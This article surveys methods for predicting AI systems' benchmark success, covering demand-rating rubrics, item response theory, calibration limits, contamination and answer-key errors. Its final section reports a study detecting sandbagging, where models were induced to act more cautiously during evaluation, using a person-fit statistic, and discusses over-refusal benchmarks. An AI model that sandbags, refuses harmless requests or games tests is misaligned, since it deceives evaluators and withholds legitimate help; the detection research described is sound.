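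The supplement reports results for three kinds of average. The best had an AUC of 0.76, and its predicted success rates were off by about 11 percentage points on average. These results are modest, but the formula needs no training once the system's profile is known.

### How well the ratings predict success

To get better predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are averaged) for each system. Each forest takes an item's 19 ratings as input and learns from that system's answers to other items. They tested the forests on new items from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks and benchmarks left out of the training data.

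Because each predictor covers a single system, AUC measures only how well it ranks the items. The paper therefore also reports calibration error, which groups predictions into ten bands and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the actual success rate in each band.

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings gave an average AUC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.01. A low calibration error is easy to achieve on these tasks, because predicting a system's average score for every item would also be well calibrated, though its AUC would be only 0.5. On new benchmarks, the AUC was 0.75 and the calibration error 0.04. This error is more informative because scores vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-4o, for example, scored 27% on ChemLLMBench and 99% on Date Arithmetic. But errors can cancel within a band if forecasts are too high on one benchmark and too low on another, so the forecast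 for a single benchmark may be further off.

The paper compares these results with two predictors that take the item's text as input. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B matched the demand ratings on familiar tasks, with an AUC of about 0.84, but its calibration error was 0.04. On new tasks it reached 0.79, against 0.81 for the ratings. A random forest using GloVe word embeddings reached 0.74. Both fell further behind the ratings on new benchmarks. GloVe dates from 2014, so it is a weak baseline, and embeddings from a modern language model would be a harder test. Once the ratings exist, training and testing a predictor on them takes about four seconds per system on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

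The supplement also reports the AUC with fewer ratings or a simpler predictor.

| Inputs and predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 19 ratings, random forest | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six most useful ratings, random forest | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All 19 ratings, logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
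| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last row comes from asking GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, 18 rubrics and a guessing scale improve on this single rating by only 0.05. The detailed ratings are still useful because an overall difficulty rating can't show whether a system failed for lack of logic or lack of science. The fourth row shows a weakness in the benchmarks, since a good part of what makes success predictable is how familiar, long and guessable the items are rather than the reasoning or knowledge they require.

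The strongest systems were harder to predict. When the items were rated by DeepSeek-V3 rather than GPT-4o, the AUC on new benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o's answers but 0.67 for those of o1, the best model in the study. The paper attributes this to a shortage of very hard items. The best models still solve many items at level 5, so any ability estimate above 5 is an extrapolation. This is a serious limit for current systems, most of which are much stronger than o1.

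### Agreement between human and machine raters

Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings on 900 items, 50 for each scale. Three of them rated each item independently, and they then met to settle large disagreements. The paper's agreement index is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings are as scattered as random ones. A value of 0.7 is conventionally considered good.

| Raters compared | Average agreement |
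| --- | --- |
| Humans with each other, before discussion | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o with the human consensus | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the human consensus | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the human consensus | 0.74 |

GPT-4o therefore applies the rubrics about as consistently as people do, and another strong model can replace it. But 0.86 still allows a typical difference of roughly one level between two raters. The human raters also helped write the paper, so outsiders who know the rubrics less well might agree less.

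Agreement between raters doesn't show that the levels are right, either. Two raters who apply the same rubric will agree even if it puts an easy item at level 4.

### For and against a reference population

Zhou and colleagues object to item response theory because its scale depends on which systems are in the response matrix, and AI systems change within months. They cite two studies that used the same statistical method, a few months apart, to look for the abilities underlying language models' scores. According to the paper's supplement, one study found three abilities and the other found one.

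An analysis of a population's scores can also fail to identify a separate ability that will matter later if the systems differ little in it. This may have been true of reasoning before reasoning models arrived. A rubric written from theory would include a reasoning scale regardless of how much the systems differed.

Measuring people's ability against annotated task demands was rarely practical, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), because rating thousands of items by hand is expensive and no student will answer thousands of questions. Language models can now do the rating, and an AI system can answer as many items as the evaluator can pay for.

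Part of the objection concerns only where zero lies on the scale. If the Rasch model fits, adding new systems to the calibration shifts every ability and difficulty by the same constant, and an analyst can prevent the shift by keeping the old difficulties fixed. The objection is much stronger when the new systems have different strengths from the old ones. If reasoning models do much better than earlier systems on the old mathematics items but no better on the old history items, adding a constant cannot make the two calibrations agree.

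Rubrics replace this problem with another, because their levels are human judgements. For the knowledge scales, the paper treats levels as stages of education, from primary school to graduate study. This suggests that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, or one in 1,000 at level 4, and the paper extends this rule of thumb to all the scales. The rule is also defined relative to a population, though a more stable one. The paper leaves proper calibration to future work.

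One of the paper's examples suggests that the calibration is needed. The Sally–Anne test asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. The paper says this may be level 4 for modelling other minds. By the rule, only about one person in 1,000 would then get it right, but most five-year-olds do.

The paper's scale is also meant to have meaningful ratios, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. In the paper, this means that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success. A logistic curve doesn't have this property. For a system with ability 4 and k = 1, the log-odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4.

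An analyst can use a system's answers to check whether the levels are at least evenly spaced. If they are, the log-odds of success should fall by the same amount at each step. Success rates of 88%, 73%, 50% and 27% at levels 2 to 5 would pass this test, since the log-odds fall by about one logit each time. Rates of 88%, 85%, 50% and 10% would fail it, because the drops are about 0.3, 1.7 and 2.2 logits. If many systems showed the same uneven drops, the rubric would probably be at fault, and the analyst could move the levels to fit. But the scale would then depend on other systems' answers again.

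The measured abilities also depend on the other items in the set. The paper calls its measurements completely independent of other tasks and systems, but they are not entirely independent of other tasks. System A, for example, has an ability of 5 in logic and 2 in science. On level-4 logic items that need no science, it succeeds 73% of the time. If half of the level-4 logic items also demand level 4 in science, it succeeds on about 9% of those, assuming it must meet both demands. Its overall success rate at level 4 is then about 41%, which makes its ability in logic look lower than 4. According to the supplement, the method depends on how demands occur together in the item set. Items with a single demand would solve the problem, but they are rare.

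### What the new system still has to do

ADeLe needs a great many answers from the new system, though none from other systems. The new system's results supply the points on its characteristic curves, and the ability profile, the simple formula and the random forest all start from those results.

Zhou and colleagues also trained one predictor on all 15 systems, with an extra input identifying the system, and it did about as well as the separate predictors. But for a sixteenth system, that input would have no meaning until the system had answered some items, like the empty column for a new language model in a latent regression.

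A shorter version of ADeLe has 6,179 items and gives similar profiles, but far fewer might be enough. By the formula for well-targeted items, 40 per scale, or 720 in total, would give each ability estimate a standard error of about 0.32 logits. This assumes that each item tests one scale and that the demand levels are correct. The supplement suggests adaptive testing based on the rated demands, but the study didn't try it.

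More ability isn't always what a system lacks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use rubrics to measure propensities, such as willingness to take risks, where too much can be as bad as too little. Each item gets a lower and an upper limit, b₁ and b₂, and the chance of success is

P(success) = A σ(a(θ − b₁)) σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the system's propensity, a sets how steeply success falls at the limits, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. If the upper limit is infinite, this becomes the ordinary two-parameter model. In this model, a system can fail a gamble because it is too cautious, even if it can calculate the odds perfectly. The study found that propensities measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and that propensities and abilities together predicted success better than either alone.

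### Thirty-five abilities in mathematics

*Beyond Scores* also gives each system a profile, but it estimates difficulty from a population's responses. A language model marks which of 35 mathematical abilities each question needs, such as geometry or multi-step problem solving. Experts reviewed the whole list of abilities and spot-checked a tenth of the marks. Each mark is yes or no, whereas ADeLe records how much of an ability the question demands.

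The method then estimates the abilities of all 41 language models and the difficulties of the questions together, from the full response matrix. For each ability that a question needs, it calculates

x = (ability − difficulty) × discrimination.

A small neural network uses these values to predict the chance of success. Its weights can't be negative, so raising an ability never lowers the prediction. Its AUC on unseen questions was 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. These figures look better than ADeLe's, but they cover only mathematics and a different set of systems, so they don't show which method is better.

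The evidence that the 35 abilities are distinct is weaker. The study compared each ability estimate with the models' accuracy on the questions that need that ability, and found a rank correlation above 0.7 in at least two of the three benchmarks for 18 abilities. But both numbers come from the same answers, so they should agree. A better check is whether ability estimates from different benchmarks agree. Nineteen abilities had more than ten questions in every benchmark, and for 14 of these the estimates had a correlation above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. This could also happen if some models were better at all mathematics.

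As with ADeLe, a new model must answer questions before its abilities can be estimated, and the estimates are relative to difficulties that depend partly on the other 41 models.

### Difficulty in bits

Neither a population's responses nor a rubric helps much in setting the difficulty of items that no person or system can solve yet. In the Rasch model, an item that every system fails has no finite difficulty estimate. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), by one of ADeLe's authors, proposes a test whose difficulty is based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

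Each item is a sequence to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", so the next term is Albania. The test treats a rule like this as a program that runs on a small language model. The item's difficulty is the lowest value, over all prompts that give the right continuation, of

cost of the prompt + log₂(tokens the model uses).

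The first part of a sequence's difficulty is −log₂ of the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt after reading the sequence, so an unexpected rule adds more bits than an obvious one. The second part is log₂ of the number of tokens the model needs to carry out the prompt. If the best prompt has a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰ and the model needs 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 40 + 10 = 50 bits. The model can continue "1, 3, 5, 7, 9" without a prompt, so the first part is zero for that sequence. Each extra bit doubles the work of a solver that searches systematically through possible rules.

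The writer of an item knows the rule, so a weak model can check an item that much stronger models can't solve. The test also rejects sequences with more than one reasonable answer. After "a, b, b, c, c", the next letter could be c if the nth letter appears n times, or d if every letter after a appears twice.

Hernández-Orallo gave the items to twelve language models. The rank correlation between difficulty in bits and success was −0.79, which is good evidence that the bits measure something real. The test also has verifiable items across a further range of about 190 bits that the strongest system can't yet solve.

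The number of bits still depends on the choice of language model, because another model would give the same prompts different probabilities. It is also only an upper bound, since nobody can search all possible prompts, and an item may have an undiscovered shortcut that makes it easier than its rating. Continuing sequences is also a narrow task. The systems' abilities in bits had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, but with only twelve systems the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. That index is itself a population-based measure, fitted to many systems' results with a model much like those of item response theory.

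## Why estimates fail for newly released systems

A method that predicts the results of existing systems well can still fail on a new one. Two reasons, covered in earlier sections, are that predicted difficulties transfer poorly to a new benchmark and that a high AUC does not rule out a large error in estimated ability. Other failures come from the systems that supplied the calibration data, or from differences between those systems and the new one.

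### Too few systems to calibrate on

AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers than large exams, which calibrate their items on thousands of people. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million answers from 444 language models, with 11 to 252 models per dataset.

The table shows roughly how this affects difficulty estimates. The middle column uses the earlier rule that each answer adds about 0.2 to the precision. The last column gives the chance that every system solves an item when each has a 90% chance of solving it. If they all solve it, the Rasch model has no finite estimate of the item's difficulty.

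| Systems | Typical error in difficulty (logits) | Chance that all solve an easy item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.67 | 31% |
| 30 | 0.41 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.003% |
| 252 | 0.14 | Practically zero |

Discrimination is even harder to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that if an item perfectly separates the stronger systems from the weaker ones, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. With few systems, this often happens by chance.

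The table is also optimistic because it treats the systems as independent. Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, and ten near-copies that fail the same items provide little more information than one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses 114 language models, chosen so that the right-or-wrong records of any two correlate below 0.8.

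Estimates can also fail because calibration often assumes that ability follows a normal curve. Zhou, Huang and colleagues point out in *Lost in Benchmarks?* that this isn't always true of AI systems. Suppose half of the reference systems have θ = −1.5 and the other half, which can reason at length, have θ = 1.5. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts 38% of systems between −0.75 and 0.75, where there are none. This error hardly affects the estimate for a system that has answered 100 questions, but the forecast for a system that has answered none comes entirely from the curve.

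Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated these problems under 18,000 conditions. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial answers with three common item response models, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods:

- marginal maximum likelihood, the standard method described in the opening section
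- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many random samples from the posterior
- variational inference, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution
- a pseudo-Siamese neural network, which has one branch for the systems and one for the items

The classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Switching to methods that scale may not solve the problem, because they can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there are few systems or their abilities aren't normally distributed. The simulated answers came from item response models, which real systems need not follow, so real data may cause further errors.

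An analyst can run a small version of this simulation on any benchmark by generating artificial answers from the fitted parameters, for the same number of systems, and checking whether a second fit recovers those parameters. This takes little computing time compared with collecting answers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that fitting 159 item response models took less than an hour of processor time, while running about 100 language models on the items took about 280 hours on graphics processors. The analyst can also attach error margins to the item parameters, as *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) does for the neural method, so that a short test can avoid items with very uncertain estimates.

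### Systems with the same score and different strengths

Even perfect calibration can't help if one number doesn't describe the new system. The latent space item response model allows for this by placing systems and items on a map:

log-odds of success = θ − b − distance between the system and the item.

If two systems both have θ = 1 and face an item at b = 0, the one 0.5 units from the item has a 62% chance of success and the one 2 units away has a 27% chance. On another item, the second system may have the better chance.

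*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* fits this model to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Items from the same task were often grouped on the map by their correct answer. Results on Web of Lies, a logic task with yes-or-no questions, show why.

| Language model | Right when the answer is "Yes" | Right when the answer is "No" |
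| --- | --- | --- |
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 |

BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma both score about 50%, so a Rasch model fitted to this task would give them nearly the same ability. But BgGPT apparently always answers "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always "No". On a short test where the correct answer is mostly "Yes", BgGPT would score far above Hebrew-Gemma.

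In another comparison, the total scores of a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 and one of DeepSeek's models differed by only 14 items, but on 2,158 of the 5,761 items one was right and the other wrong. That alone is weak evidence against a single ability, because two equally able systems with an even chance on every item would disagree on about 2,880 items by luck. A separate test with 100 of the language models provides more convincing evidence. Adding map positions improved predictions of held-out answers in all ten trials, even after the model allowed for each system's results by task and correct answer. The average log-loss fell modestly, from 0.354 to 0.332.

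These differences can change rankings considerably. Removing the estimated effect of the correct-answer category from the scores dropped Phi-3 from rank 396 to 814 and raised the DeepSeek model from 344 to 97. The median language model moved 61 places. Today's leading systems probably don't answer "Yes" to everything, but they can still be much better at mathematics than at history.

A new system's position on the map is also unknown, but an analyst can at least check whether a single ability scale fits the reference systems. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranks the systems by success rate and the items by how many systems solve them, then measures how often the results contradict each ranking. It accepts a benchmark only if both contradiction rates are at most 0.3.

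The analyst can estimate the new system's ability separately on each part of the benchmark. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which audits benchmarks question by question to find which capabilities they measure, could help to choose the parts. But comparing the estimates requires a fairly long test. With 25 well-targeted items in each of two parts, the standard error is 0.4 logits for each estimate and 0.57 for the difference between them, so only a gap of more than about 1.1 logits would be clear evidence of uneven strengths.

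### Hold-outs by family and release date

Researchers test how well a method works on new systems by holding out some existing ones. Which systems they hold out can matter more than which method they use.

Suppose abilities vary between families with a standard deviation of 1 and within a family with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the newest systems are on average 1 logit better than the rest. A simple method estimates a system's ability as the average ability of its relatives, or of all the reference systems if it has no relatives. The table shows this method's typical error in three tests.

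| Systems held out | Basis of the forecast | Typical error (logits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random selection | Close relatives | 0.3 |
| One whole family at a time | All other families | 1.0 |
| New families released after a certain date | All older systems | 1.4 |

Every row uses the same method, but a random hold-out makes it look more than four times as accurate as it would be for a new developer's first system. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out a random quarter of their language models, so their results apply best to systems like those already tested.

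*Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* instead held out a whole model family at a time. The paper calls its results conservative because an evaluator's reference set will often include relatives of the new system. That is reasonable for a new version of a familiar model, but the test can also use newer families to predict an older one, which is easier than predicting the next advance. The paper notes that a forecast copied from the most similar reference model can't exceed the best reference score, although forecasts from its main method, a linear regression, can.

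Splitting systems by release date comes closest to the real task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) did this with a method in which a language model compares transcripts, the full records of how two systems solved an item. The paper used systems released in one half-year as references for those released in the next. For systems from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error in ability was 0.26, or a typical error of about 0.5.

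The same approach failed badly on mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models entered the data. The mean squared error was 0.24 for three models without extended reasoning but 6.20 for five reasoning models, because the method underestimated their abilities by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On a Rasch scale, underestimating ability by 2.5 logits means forecasting an 8% chance of success when the true chance is 50%. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts lowered the mean squared error to 3.37, so the longer text was at most part of the cause.

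An evaluator should therefore test a method at several past dates. If its forecasts for later systems were too low by 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 logits, it is sensible to add the average, 1.0, to the next forecast, and the spread gives some idea of the remaining error. This correction works when progress is steady, but it would not have accounted for reasoning models, because the record contained nothing like them.

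### Systems that solve every item

A system that solves every item could have any ability above a certain level, so its maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. A perfect score on 100 items of difficulty b = 0 still rules out low abilities, since a system with ability θ below about 3.5 would have less than a 5% chance of getting every item right.

If the analyst adds a prior, the estimate depends mostly on that prior. With a prior mean of 0, the most probable ability is 3.4 if the standard deviation is 1 and 4.5 if it is 2. The analyst can't tell from the items which estimate is closer to the truth.

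Benchmarks lose most of their value before scores reach 100%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* calculates 4p(1 − p) for each system, where p is its success rate, and requires an average of at least 0.3. If all systems had the same score, the average would fall below 0.3 for scores above about 92% or below about 8%. Near 100%, many of the remaining failures may also come from errors in the answer key, so a gap between 97% and 98% may reflect little difference in ability.

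The usual remedy is to write harder items, but this takes time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* instead tests whether correct solutions contain information about ability that the score leaves out. Two systems may both fix a bug, for example, but one goes straight to the cause while the other tries six wrong ideas first. The study simulated saturation in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity:

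1. Take seven or eight reference models from one half-year and eight target models from the next.
2. Treat an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solve it.
3. Estimate every model's ability from the other, harder items with an item response model.
4. Give the forecasting method only correct solutions to the saturated items, plus the reference models' abilities.
5. Compare its forecasts for the target models with their abilities from step 3.

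The table gives the mean squared error for the 16 target models.

| Method | All areas | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the reference models | 1.37 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| Transcript length and style | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| Rating one transcript at a time | 1.01 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Comparing two transcripts | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

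Comparing pairs was by far the best method, but in separate analyses of each area, its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The baseline is also weak because it assigns newer models the average ability of older ones, so part of its error comes from general progress. If the new models were 1 unit better on average, that alone would add 1.0 to the squared error. A baseline that extended the past trend would have been a harder test.

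Some evidence suggests that the method can extrapolate. Its error didn't grow noticeably as target models got further ahead of the strongest reference model, but the other methods' errors did. It also beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose developers don't reveal the models' full reasoning. However, hiding the reasoning raised the squared error for the open models in coding from 0.18 to 0.62.

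But the method isn't reliable enough to replace harder items. In tests on earlier periods, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten half-year and subject combinations for mathematics and science. It also needs transcripts from the new system, so it can extend a test that the system has passed but can't replace testing.

### Leaked answers and changed test conditions

So far, we have assumed that an item is equally difficult for everyone. Psychometricians call it differential item functioning when test-takers from two groups have the same ability but different chances of success on an item.

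Allowing a system to reason for longer could make some items easier but not others. Suppose a mathematics item and a history item both have b = 1 for systems that answer immediately. With more time to reason, the difficulty of the mathematics item might fall to b = −1, while the history item stays at 1 because the system either remembers the fact or doesn't. A system with θ = 0 then has a 73% chance of answering the mathematics item correctly and a 27% chance of answering the history item correctly. An analyst who uses the old difficulties will overestimate the system's ability if the test is mostly mathematics.

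If extra reasoning made every item easier by the same amount, the results would look exactly like those of a system with higher ability. An analyst can therefore detect differential item functioning only when difficulty changes more for some items than for others, and needs some items whose difficulty hasn't changed to measure it.

The wording and language of an item can also change its difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fits separate item response models to 11 language versions of a set of school mathematics problems, so the same problem's difficulty can be compared across languages. The language models it tests all have fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the difficulties may not hold for much larger systems.

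The scoring method can also affect estimates. In a second experiment with 18 language models and 2,399 items, *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* compares scoring multiple-choice questions by the option text to which the model assigns the highest probability with scoring them by the most probable option letter. Scoring by letter made the results depend more on which option was correct, even when the prompt was identical. Among 17 of these models, the ranking from letter scoring still had a correlation of 0.98 with a ranking from text scoring without letters, but a statistical adjustment for letter preferences lowered this to 0.88. Testing a new system with the scoring method used in calibration is therefore safer than correcting for a different method afterwards.

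When the test conditions have to change, the evaluator can rerun a few calibrated systems with the new prompt, tools or reasoning budget. If they now solve many more of the mathematics items but no more of the history items, the old difficulty estimates for the mathematics items no longer apply.

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data, is harder to deal with because it may affect only the new system. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that scores on a leaked coding benchmark can be real and reproducible but measure memorisation instead of coding ability.

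The effect of memorised answers on the estimate of θ depends on the difficulty of the test. Suppose a system with θ = 0 has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and performs on the rest as the Rasch model predicts.

| Test | Share correct | Estimated θ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All items at b = 0 | 65% | 0.6 |
| All items at b = 2 | 38% | 1.5 |
| Long adaptive test | 50% | 0.9 |

Leaked answers inflate the estimate more on hard items, because the system would otherwise have failed most of them. The error is larger on an adaptive test than on the b = 0 test, because each memorised answer leads to a harder item.

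*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that 72 language models released after June 2024 generally scored higher on MMLU-Pro than 66 models from before November 2023 did on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro is meant to be harder. Total scores can't show whether this is because the newer models are more able or because they were trained on some of the questions.

One check for contamination is to compare the system's estimated ability on old items with its estimated ability on items written after its training ended. For the case in the first row of the table, the two estimates should differ by about 0.6 logits. With 100 items of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 logits, so the check would often miss contamination of this size.

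Wrong answer keys provide a cleverer check, because a system that has learned the key will also have learned its mistakes. To find such mistakes, Land and Bikel used a four-parameter model:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

The new parameter d is the chance that an extremely able system matches the answer key. They fitted each item twice, with d = 1 and with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fitted better, which means that stronger systems are less likely to match the key. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 produced by weighing the judgements of several strong models. Some of those reference labels may be wrong too.

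Land and Bikel then looked for language models that agreed with the wrong answer keys. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that rates other models' answers, matched 78% of them, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have accidentally trained it on the test items or tuned it too closely to the benchmark. The answers don't show which happened, but either is a reason not to trust its score.

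### Checks on eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran such checks on 192 language models and 5,255 safety items. The items come from benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless requests that look harmful, and tells the truth.

The researchers first compared item response models and rejected the Rasch model on all eight benchmarks because items differed greatly in discrimination. Adding parameters for guessing and occasional slips rarely improved the fit, so they used the two-parameter model. In the split-half check described earlier, the most discriminating items on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, kept 38% of their discrimination without priors and 76% with them.

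They also found that a single safety ability isn't enough to describe how models differ across the benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities, while three explained 77%. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, were between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses everything would do very well on HarmBench and very badly on OR-Bench-Hard. A high estimate of a new model's ability from HarmBench could therefore lead to a wrong prediction that it will also do well on OR-Bench-Hard.

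To check individual models, the researchers used a person-fit statistic called l_z, which measures how unusual a set of answers is for a system's estimated ability:

l_z = (ℓ − E) / S.

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the system's answers, and E and S are the mean and standard deviation that the item response model predicts for ℓ. Suppose a Rasch test has ten items at b = −2 and ten at b = 2, and two systems each get ten right, so both have θ = 0. One solves nine easy items and one hard one, which gives l_z = 0.3. The other solves five of each, which gives l_z = −5.3, so its answers don't fit the model even though its total is normal.

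The study tested whether l_z can detect sandbagging, in which a system deliberately behaves differently during a test. The researchers told language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only some. They set the threshold to flag 10% of normal models.

| Where the model was more cautious | Flagged by l_z |
| --- | --- |
| Its weakest category of harmful requests | 90% |
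| Requests containing a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every request | 35% |

A model that is more cautious on every request looks like a normal model with a higher ability, so l_z usually misses it. Comparing the model's ability on a 40-item test with its earlier estimate caught 84% of these cases, and using both checks caught 94% to 97% of all sandbagging. But a newly released system has no earlier estimate, so an evaluator would have only l_z and would miss about two thirds of the systems that were cautious throughout.

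A flag doesn't prove sandbagging either, so it is better used as a reason to read the system's answers. If 5 of 100 new systems sandbagged selectively, l_z would flag about 5 of the sandbagging systems and about 10 normal ones. A new kind of system with unusual strengths could also get a low l_z without any attempt to deceive.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their short tests may not stay informative for future models. They removed items that every tested model answered the same way, since these can't distinguish between those models. Some of those items might distinguish between later models, so an evaluator should keep the removed items and recalibrate as new systems appear.
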